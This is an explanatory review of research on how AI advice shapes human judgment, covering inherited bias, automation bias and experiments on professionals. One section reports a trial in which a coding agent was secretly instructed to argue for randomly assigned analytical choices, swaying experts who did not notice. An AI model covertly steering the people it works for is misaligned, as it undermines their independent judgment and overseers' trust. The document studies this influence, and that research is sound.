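For harsh marks, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger under the AI label after adjusting for differences between teachers, subjects and counties. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis does support a difference between the two cases.

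The larger problem is that much of the error remained under either label. A teacher who accepted the suggestion would have been three points out. Even with the correct answers in front of them, teachers were out by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. If an AI were consistently three points too harsh and teachers corrected it at this rate, pupils would still lose about a point and a half after human review.

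No group marked the same work without a suggestion, so some of that distance may come from the teachers' own marking habits, such as giving credit for effort. The experiment also can't show whether a run of harsh marks would have made the teachers suspicious, because each teacher saw only one suggested mark.

It is unclear why the AI label mattered for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent, but they also report that teachers rated the human marker as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers answered the competence questions after choosing their mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

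### Bias that outlasts the AI

Reviewers who learn an AI's bias, rather than just accepting a single biased recommendation, can repeat it in cases they judge without the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this in three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants who classified cases with help from a biased AI kept making the same errors as the AI when they continued without it. According to the University of Deusto, where Vicente and Matute work, participants who worked unaided from the start did not show this effect.

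A later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, used the same two-stage design. Participants classified images of tissue, and the AI was always wrong about one type of sample. They saw ten of these samples with its advice and then five without. Warning people that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up. This also supports the original finding, since the warning could only reduce the bias if people were inheriting it.

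A small bias can also grow as it passes from people to an AI and back. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed groups of twelve faces to 50 people for half a second each and asked whether the faces in each group were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers then answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

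The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers matched the truth only 63% of the time. A network can learn to use features of the faces if they predict the answer well, but if nothing does, its best guess is whichever answer is more common. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on two artificial sets of answers, each with 53% "more sad". The network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points when the answers were otherwise accurate, but it answered "more sad" every time when they were random.

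A new group of 50 people worked with the network that had learned from human answers, giving their own answer for each group of faces before seeing the network's. Beforehand, 49.9% of their answers were "more sad". While they worked with the network, that share rose to an average of 56.3% of their first answers, reaching 61.4% in the final block. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no significant change. Answering first stops people from anchoring on the advice for the current case, but here the advice on earlier cases still influenced their answers.

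Believing the advice came from an AI made people more likely to act on it. When the network disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17% of the time if the researchers had told them it was a person.

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot compared systematic bias with random error. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots was travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by about 25 percentage points on average. Another made errors of the same average size, but in both directions. People's own estimates were 0.6 points too high at the start and 2.7 points too high while they worked with the biased algorithm. The noisy algorithm did not significantly shift their estimates.

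That shift is small compared with the algorithm's 25-point bias. In a follow-up, 50 people worked for longer with only the biased algorithm, and their average bias reached about 5 points and was still rising. People also thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had changed their judgements by the same amount.

People can pick up a bias without receiving any advice. Glickman and Sharot asked the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. After seeing some of these images, participants became more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager from a row of six faces. The choices of a comparison group that saw abstract patterns did not change.

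These were unfamiliar tasks or quick impressions, so the results may not apply to an experienced pathologist, who has years of other cases to compare with an AI's errors. The face experiment also followed only one round of the feedback loop, so it doesn't show that the bias would keep growing if a second network were trained on the newly biased people's judgments. The same process can also improve judgment, as people who worked with the accurate dot algorithm became more accurate in their own estimates.

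### Do people accept only the biases they already share?

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested another possibility, which they call *selective adherence*, in which people follow an algorithm more when its advice fits a stereotype. In their experiments in the Netherlands, an algorithm or a human expert gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, but they were more likely to follow either one's prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

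Those participants were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they did not find the stereotype effect. They ran the repeat shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. This work therefore provides no direct evidence that officials adhere to algorithmic advice selectively, and it is uncertain how far the effect extends beyond the sample that showed it.

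The competing accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Biased advice that fits a stereotype | Biased advice that contradicts a stereotype | Decisions after the AI has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General deference | People follow it | People follow it just as often | The AI's bias disappears |
| Selective adherence | People follow it | People reject it more often | People's own prejudices remain |
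| Learned bias | People follow it, increasingly over time | People follow it, increasingly over time | The AI's bias persists |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find automation bias, but they tested whether people followed an algorithm more than a human expert, and their participants may have deferred to both. Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment compared AI advice with no advice, so the two results don't contradict each other.

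The hiring experiment is a better test of whether stereotypes matter, because the researchers varied the direction of the bias. For high-status jobs, severe bias in favour of White applicants raised the rate of majority-White selections by 41 points compared with no AI, and severe bias in the opposite direction lowered it by 40. For low-status jobs, advice that contradicted the stereotype moved people more than advice that fitted it (43 points compared with 28), which is the opposite of what selective adherence predicts.

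In an exploratory analysis, participants who said the AI's advice was unimportant mostly resisted severe bias that matched stereotypes, but not bias that went against stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that familiar discrimination is easier to recognise. If so, an AI with an unfamiliar bias could be harder to supervise than one with a familiar bias.

One objection is that these participants showed no clear racial preference when choosing alone, so the AI had little prejudice to reinforce. They did associate White people with high status in the implicit test and in direct questions about Black and Hispanic people, but neither measure predicted their choices. People who discriminate when unaided would be a harder test.

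A study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), came closer to that test with professionals. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The study found that participants were equally likely to follow either AI (55% for both, according to an earlier summary of the experiment), and that their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased one.

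The fair AI reduced gender bias in participants' decisions, but not nationality bias. So a human overseer can fail to correct an AI's discrimination, and can also discriminate when the AI does not.

In the earlier summary, Gaudeul and colleagues also report that participants tended to endorse suggestions that matched their own views. People who ignored the AI would show the same pattern, so this doesn't by itself show selective adherence. Suppose a bank employee, working alone, would favour a local applicant over an equally good foreign one 70% of the time. That employee would agree with 70% of recommendations for the local applicant and 30% of those for the foreign one while ignoring the AI. Prejudice that happened to match the advice could likewise explain some of the apparent adherence in the Dutch experiment.

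Comparing people's decisions with and without AI advice can separate the two explanations. Gaudeul and colleagues did this and found that participants' choices reflected their own preferences equally in both cases. That counts against the idea that AI advice strengthens the effect of people's prejudices, but it also means the advice did not weaken that effect.

The evidence that people adopt an AI's bias whatever its direction is stronger than the evidence that they accept only the biases they share. It is strongest for close calls, where no single recommendation looks wrong. Neither the hiring experiment nor the Joint Research Centre's tested whether the bias lasted after the advice stopped. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an article by the hiring researchers, presents their result as building on similar findings from the face and medical experiments.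 If the lasting effects in those experiments also occur in hiring, withdrawing a biased tool would not immediately restore recruiters' earlier judgement.

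## Who decides when there is no single right answer?

Many professional decisions are close calls, like the choice between equally good applicants in the hiring experiment. Two competent economists can measure the effect of the same policy with different methods, and each can defend their choice. If an AI tends to recommend one of those methods and an economist accepts the recommendation, nobody has made a mistake.

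Researchers can't measure overreliance in such cases, because neither option is wrong. Agreement rates don't measure it either, since they include choices the economist would have made anyway.

One alternative is to judge advice against each person's own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* profiled participants' values and built three AI advisers for each person to consult on everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision that the person's values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. However, a person's values may not settle a choice between two statistical methods.

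A researcher can also measure an AI's influence without knowing which answer is right, by choosing at random which answer the AI favours. Suppose 100 analysts must each pick method A or method B, and a coin flip decides which one each analyst's AI will favour. The flip is unrelated to the analysts' training or the data, so on average the two groups differ only in which method their AI favours. If 84% choose A when the AI favours A, and 12% choose A when it favours B, the AI's preference has shifted the share choosing A by 72 percentage points.

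### A farm programme and five coin flips

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial of this kind in October 2026. The company's summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes the assumption being tested, which is that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the results. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment.

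The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, explains that about 40% of members had enrolled and the board wanted to know whether to expand the service or close it. Expansion would be worthwhile if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board had not defined productivity. Participants analysed records from the farms and recommended what to do.

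They had to make four analytical decisions along the way. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
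| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

*Difference-in-differences* compares how much enrolled farms changed after joining with how much the others changed over the same period. *Levels adjustment* compares the two groups' productivity directly and corrects for other differences between them. Both are standard, and each can mislead if its assumptions fail. The choice of farms depends on the question, because farmers who wanted an advisory service may benefit more from it than others would.

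Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For each participant and each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would lean towards. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the paper, says the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

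### What the agent's lean changed

Participants chose the agent's preferred option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The table gives the four effects that Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered in advance to test. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the agent's lean made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | *p*-value |
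|---|---|---|
| Option chosen in the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching from a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 86% and the 72 points describe the same result. If 72% of choices would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently, half of the remaining 28% would match the agent's lean by luck, which adds 14 points and brings the total to 86%. This assumes that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it. If some people did, more than 72% of choices depended on the agent's lean.

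According to KIberblick, participants who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed it. The effect was 53 percentage points, so only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them. This comparison shows how often people change their minds even when the agent doesn't oppose them, which the pathology experiment could not show.

The effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant, but each participant made only one recommendation, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agent could also have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices, which had already narrowed it. For example, if the service raised yield per hectare by 6% but yield relative to cost by only 1%, an analyst who accepts the agent's choice of measure has nearly settled the recommendation before discussing it.

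Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the coin flips for the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This finding is less certain than the main result because the researchers had not planned the test and the sample was small.

The trial had other weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, although an effect of 72 points is unlikely to depend on that. The trial used only one task, with artificial data. Participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agricultural economist with firm views on how to measure productivity might have resisted more.

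### The people who worked without the agent

Another 11 recruits chose not to use the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, 55% of their analyses had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent.

These differences don't reliably measure how much the agent helped, because people chose whether to use it, and those who declined may have been less skilled, less practised with the software or less interested in the task. The 55% figure represents six of 11 people's analyses, so one more or one fewer would change it by nine points. Still, a gap this large makes it plausible that the agent prevented some errors.

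If it did, following the agent may have been sensible for an analyst who wanted a sound report quickly. That makes the agent's influence harder to notice. The code runs, the method is respectable, and a colleague who checks the report finds no errors, yet the cooperative may have closed its advisory service because of a coin flip.

### What participants said afterwards

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and nobody suspected that its preferences had been set in advance.

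The 15% figure doesn't prove that the other 85% were unaware of the agent's influence. Analysts asked to justify a method normally give statistical reasons, and "the software suggested it" would be a poor justification even when true. The ownership rating is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because it concerned the final recommendation, where the agent had the least direct influence, and nearly half of participants did not call that recommendation more their own.

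The explanations were still not a reliable record of how people had reached their decisions. A manager reading them would have seen competent reasons and, in most cases, no sign that an agent had supplied some of them. Turner, who writes about data science, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Experts can fail to notice outside influence on their judgment even when no AI is involved. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, yet they anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and neighbourhood.

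Records of who made each decision also can't show whether the agent's advice changed it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and list the important decisions in each. It credited people with about 70% of planning decisions, which include what to do and which approach to take. But such a count could credit the choice to an analyst who reads the agent's case for yield per hectare and then types "use that". Only an experiment that varies the agent's preference can show whether the analyst would have chosen differently.

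### Were they persuaded, or did they not care?

The agent's arguments may have convinced people. Most participants who had taken a side switched when the agent disagreed, and most later repeated its reasoning. Its case was also easy to make, because both options were defensible and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one.

Experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggest why a one-sided case from an AI might persuade people. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who argued against their initial view. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans,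 and many said its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing.

The farm trial did not include an adviser presented as human, so it can't show whether the analysts would have deferred as much to a colleague.

There is also good evidence that participants were indifferent. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Someone with no opinion about how to weight imaginary farms loses nothing by accepting the first reasonable suggestion. Indifference could also explain why participants repeated the agent's arguments, since someone who went along without much thought could use them when later asked for reasons.

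Indifference doesn't easily explain why people abandoned positions they had already stated, but some of those positions may have been weak first impressions. The switching result also probably comes from a minority of decisions, because the agent usually spoke first.

Both readings are probably true of different decisions, but we can't tell from the trial how many belong to each. The coin flip lets us measure how much the agent's lean changed people's choices, but not why. A further trial could have some agents state a preference without giving reasons. If people followed those agents just as often, the arguments could not have mattered much. Researchers could also make participants defend their choices before a real board, which should reduce deference if people deferred because they didn't care.

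Alex Imas, a researcher at Google DeepMind quoted by 新智元, overstated the result by calling it classic subliminal manipulation. The agent made its arguments openly, and participants could have asked for counterarguments at any time. But they couldn't see that the agent would have argued the opposite if the coin had landed the other way.

### Rejecting advice can still lower confidence

An AI can also affect people who keep their own answer. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems*. After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much money to give that player and predicted how much the other had given in return. They then rated their confidence, saw what they believed was an AI's estimate, and made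 a final prediction.

The researchers set the estimate above or below each person's first prediction, so everyone received advice that conflicted with their own view. No AI had analysed the conversation. People were less confident afterwards, and those who rejected the advice lost more confidence than those who accepted it.

Losing some confidence when an adviser disagrees is often reasonable, and it doesn't mean the person's answer got worse. The study had no comparison group without advice, so part of the fall in confidence may have come from asking people to rate their confidence twice. That is a harder way to explain the larger fall among people who rejected the advice, but they chose to reject it and may already have differed from the others.

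How people used the advice depended on how well they judged their own accuracy. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

If people find it uncomfortable to disagree with an AI, they may gradually stop disagreeing, but a single-session study can't test whether they do. In the farm trial, participants who always followed the agent's lean were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. An employer therefore can't use confidence to tell which analysts have reached their own conclusions.

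### When many teams use the same model

A single analyst who follows an AI on a defensible choice may do no harm. The risk grows when many analysts follow the same AI, because readers normally treat agreement between separate teams as evidence that a conclusion doesn't depend on one team's preferences.

Suppose ten teams face a choice on which unaided analysts would split evenly. If they decide independently, the chance that at least nine pick the same option is about 2%. If they all use the same model, which leans toward one option, and each team follows it 86% of the time, the chance rises to about 58%. Even if the teams never spoke to each other and each sincerely reports that it reached its own decision, a reader who counts nine or ten independent opinions is mostly counting one model's lean several times.

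The farm trial's design hid this effect. It used coin flips to assign participants agents with different leans, so their choices varied and would have looked like healthy disagreement. Ordinary users of one model aren't randomly assigned different leans. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If it had chosen at random, any particular set of five would have come up about 3% of the time.

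The 58% is an illustration rather than a forecast, because an agent without instructions to favour one side may argue less forcefully, and teams differ in how they phrase requests and what they already believe.

IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of false consensus, including in AI safety reviews, where people might use a model to help judge similar models. In a post on its survey of 1,260 quantitative researchers, Anthropic raises a similar concern about social science, that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of society. Readers could discount this kind of agreement if they knew which model each team had used and which choices it had suggested, but most of the farm analysts' explanations would not have included this information.

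## Why do people accept wrong advice, and who is less prone to it?

The farm analysts may have followed the agent because it persuaded them, or because they didn't mind which method they used. Neither explanation fits a radiologist who wants to find the cancer but still accepts a wrong one-line suggestion. Psychologists have proposed other explanations, including wandering attention, trust earned by past accuracy, the effort of checking, fluent wording and the wish to share responsibility. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

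### Attention and trust

In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this happens to experts as well as novices. Skitka's flight simulator study fits this account, because steering with a joystick left the students less time to watch the gauges. The British screening readers, who looked less at cancers the AI had missed, fit it too.

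Inattention is a weaker explanation when people look directly at the wrong advice. Beck and colleagues' participants spent as long on wrong values as on right ones, but accepted most of the wrong values that broke the rules.

People's expectations also affect whether they accept wrong advice. Pearson, Dror and colleagues describe research on fingerprint systems that search a database and rank the most likely matches, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. Because examiners rely on the system to put the true match at the top, they declare more false matches among the top candidates and miss more true matches further down.

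People can also trust an AI instead of checking the evidence again. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, cite a study in which ten trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then with an AI. The AI changed their rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. When only their confidence changed, they gave trust in the AI as the reason 83.4% of the time, rather than anything they had found by re-examining the image.

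It is less clear how much of this trust comes from an AI's recent record. Dratsch and colleagues did not include a comparison group that started without the ten correct suggestions, and in Beck and colleagues' experiment, early errors made no meaningful difference.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* analysed people's choices and reaction times with a model in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to accept or reject the advice. Participants started closer to accepting than to rejecting, which is sensible when most of the advice is correct. They needed more evidence to decide on an algorithm's advice than on a human's, but they agreed with both about equally often.

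Checking also takes time. It is worth doing if

error rate × chance of detecting an error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose a check detects 60% of errors, an undetected error costs £100, and each check takes £2 of the reviewer's time.

| AI's error rate | Expected saving per check | Worth £2? | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £6.00 | Yes | 4% of cases |
| 5% | £3.00 | Yes | 2% of cases |
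| 3% | £1.80 | No | 3% of cases |
| 2% | £1.20 | No | 2% of cases |

If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, a reviewer who follows this rule stops checking. Undetected errors still fall from 4% of cases to 2%, but the reviewer now misses every error the AI makes. An experimenter who then planted a mistake would measure a catch rate of zero and might call it automation bias, even though checking would have taken more effort than it was worth.

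More errors can go undetected when an AI improves. If its error rate falls from 5% to 3% and the reviewer stops checking its advice, undetected errors rise from 2% of cases to 3%. The total cost per case still falls from £4 to £3, because each check cost £2.

The calculation is not reassuring when somebody else bears the loss. If an error costs a job applicant £100 but costs the recruiter only £10 in embarrassment, the recruiter expects to save just 60p by checking, even at a 10% error rate. It is then rational for the recruiter to skip the check, even though that is bad for the applicant.

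Reviewers also rarely know the error rate, and those who stop checking lose their best way of finding out. If a software update raised the rate from 2% to 10%, they would have good reason to start checking again but might not notice the change. The formula leaves out correct answers that reviewers wrongly overturn, which would make checking even less worthwhile.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

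If people weigh costs in this way, they should be more careful when mistakes cost them money. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this as part of five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

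Some participants also had advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment they could consult it live. The later experiments used wrong answers the researchers had saved, and in the last one the advice appeared unrequested. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

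| Experiment | Money at stake? | "I don't know": without AI → with AI | Correct: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | No | 36% → 6% | – |
| Saved AI answers, on request | No | 44% → 3% | – |
| Same, with confidence ratings | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Same, without confidence ratings | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes, with reminders | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
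| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes, with reminders | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The AI filled gaps in people's knowledge, but it also led them away from right answers. In the fourth experiment, with no money at stake, people without the AI gave 40 wrong answers per 100 questions, and people with it gave 87. Of the 47 extra errors, 30 replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer.

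People with the AI were also far more confident, averaging 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it. With money at stake, the averages were 73.5 and 37.7.

The risk of losing money made people slightly more careful. In the fourth experiment, participants who could lose money consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for the other participants. Their accuracy was 16% rather than 11%, and they said "I don't know" 8% of the time rather than 2%. People without the AI still said "I don't know" five times as often.

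Under these payments, participants should answer only if they have more than a 50% chance of being right. People with the AI felt about 74% confident, so by their own estimate they should have answered. But they were right so rarely that the payment rule implies an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions in the fourth experiment, compared with 3 cents for people without the AI. This suggests that the main problem was misplaced confidence, and higher stakes do little to help people who already feel sure.

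Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results can't reflect sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that. Several leading models often answered the same questions correctly, though all of them failed the hardest one, so someone used to a good chatbot had reason to expect help. The experiments show how much damage a bad adviser can do before people notice, not whether trusting it was foolish at the start. If the AI had usually been right, fewer "I don't know" answers would mostly have been an improvement.

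These experiments also don't show why the AI was so convincing. People may have trusted it, or having an answer at hand may have made committing to one feel less risky. Fluent wording could also have stopped people from noticing their own doubt. Pearson and colleagues point out that people judge a speaker's credibility partly from pauses and rephrasing, which an AI's answers generally lack. An experiment could test this by giving the same wrong answer in both confident and hesitant wording. Tomaino's finding that people argue back less with an AI is another possible explanation, although it comes from debates about opinions.

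### Experience, and what it can check

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that knowledge helped people resist bad advice. They gave 20 radiology residents, doctors training as specialists, written reports of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo drafted the cases and two radiologists checked them. Each report included an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was either sound or wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents then chose a BI-RADS category and a management plan, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

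| Residents | Right plan with a sound estimate | Right plan with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage, cancers only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced, cancers only | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The advanced residents barely changed their plans. They also noticed the errors, rating their confidence in the AI's estimate at 5 out of 5 when it was sound and 1 when it was wrong. The early-stage residents' ratings fell only from 4 to 3. Each group had just ten people, and the advanced residents' better result on cancers with wrong estimates could easily be due to chance. The advanced residents had all completed a placement in breast imaging, so the study can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of their extra years of experience.

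In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The difference may be due to the task. The residents read a description of each lump or shadow, so somebody else had already done the visual work, and a risk estimate that was far too low would contradict the text. Their answers were also scored in three broad groups of categories, so small disagreements didn't matter. Experience seems to protect people when it gives them a way to check the advice, but much less when the judgement is subtle.

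Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees were also sharing responsibility with the AI and relying on its number for reassurance. They report that residents who had chosen the right category still followed a wrong estimate to the wrong plan 19.4% of the time, whereas 4.3% of evaluations combined a wrong category with the right plan.

The 4.3% doesn't fit the study's own totals. When the estimates were wrong, residents chose the right category 93 times out of 150 and the right plan 101 times. If 18 of those 93 had the wrong plan, at least 26 evaluations, or 17%, must have combined a wrong category with the right plan. The evidence that residents gave up the plan more readily than the category is therefore weak. The study also didn't ask residents who they felt was responsible, and the patients were fictional, so nobody could be blamed for a mistake.

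Experiments on accountability test the idea more directly, but their results conflict. In one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, people followed fewer wrong instructions when they were accountable for accuracy. Formal accountability made no difference among the professional pilots Mosier and colleagues studied.

Expertise protects people less when the influence is not an obvious mistake. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) distinguishes rejecting a bad suggestion from noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted. A scientist can reject every edit an AI proposes to a grant application and still end up worrying about the weakness the AI picked out. Requarth also describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence. The number they rolled influenced their sentences,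 although every one of them could have explained why dice are irrelevant.

Knowing about AI may help people resist wrong advice less than knowing the subject does. In a study Requarth describes, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but worse at judging it. The trial of 44 AI-trained physicians also found substantial harm from flawed advice, though it had no untrained group for comparison.

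Warnings have mixed results too. They reduced errors in the medical experiments described earlier, where participants could look for a wrong diagnosis or label. Requarth reports that warnings made no difference when an AI with a political slant suggested how to complete people's sentences in essays on subjects such as the death penalty. Participants' opinions still moved towards the AI's slant, and most described its suggestions as reasonable and balanced. To work, a warning may need to give people something specific to look for.

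### Disliking AI offers little protection

Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети? Это не мешает им влиять на ваш кошелёк*, a Russian news report, describes three experiments relevant to whether people who distrust AI resist its advice. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes asked more than 1,250 people whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. Participants then made an investment decision with real money, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change their decision.

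AI advice changed people's investments about as much as human advice did. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less. Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike a technology for reasons that hardly affect how they judge a particular piece of advice.

Preferences did affect how well people used information. Musso and Kappes (2023) presented two experiments in which people played 26 or 32 rounds of an investment game. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, which describes two studies that also had 716 participants in total, reports that people with strong preferences made better use of information from the source they preferred. Distrust could therefore make people worse at using an AI without reducing its influence on them.

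Those results don't show that people followed bad advice, because the researchers measured influence and not the quality of the decisions. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested bad advice by having participants choose between two index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants choosing that fund by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade influenced participants less than the chatbot did.

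Pearson and colleagues found some evidence that wariness of AI helps. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Each face came with a verdict, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half the verdicts were wrong. Among those told the verdicts came from an AI, people with fewer worries about AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. The link was not significant among those told the verdicts came from other people.

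That comparison doesn't show that the link is specific to AI advice, because a link can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between the groups isn't significant. Enthusiasm for AI, which the questionnaire measured separately from worry, made no detectable difference. Overall, participants followed AI and human verdicts about equally often.

The researchers also conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, since they agreed with it 76% of the time when it was right and only 43% when it was wrong. But people who ignored the guidance would show a similar pattern if they could tell the faces apart. In earlier research without guidance, people classified faces like these correctly about 67% of the time, so they would have agreed with the guidance roughly 67% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. By that comparison, the guidance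 raised agreement by about 9 points when it was right and 10 when it was wrong, so participants had little or no ability to tell right guidance from wrong beyond their own skill at judging faces.

Participants were also poor judges of how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces.

### Cautious doctors can still misread an AI

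Doctors who are sceptical of AI give its advice less weight. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 primary care doctors from more than a fifth of Denmark's clinics. The doctors assessed written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving one more piece of evidence. The researchers presented this evidence as either an AI prediction or the result of a routine urine dipstick test, with the same accuracy in both cases.

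Physicians changed their estimates 41% less when the evidence came from the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Those who ignored it worked at clinics that used less technology, but they practiced and prescribed similarly to their colleagues.

This caution was indiscriminate. The AI was as accurate as the dipstick, so giving it less weight meant discarding useful information. Physicians who did use it wrongly treated positive and negative results as equally informative. They also counted the same evidence twice when the AI's prediction came with a second signal that added nothing new.

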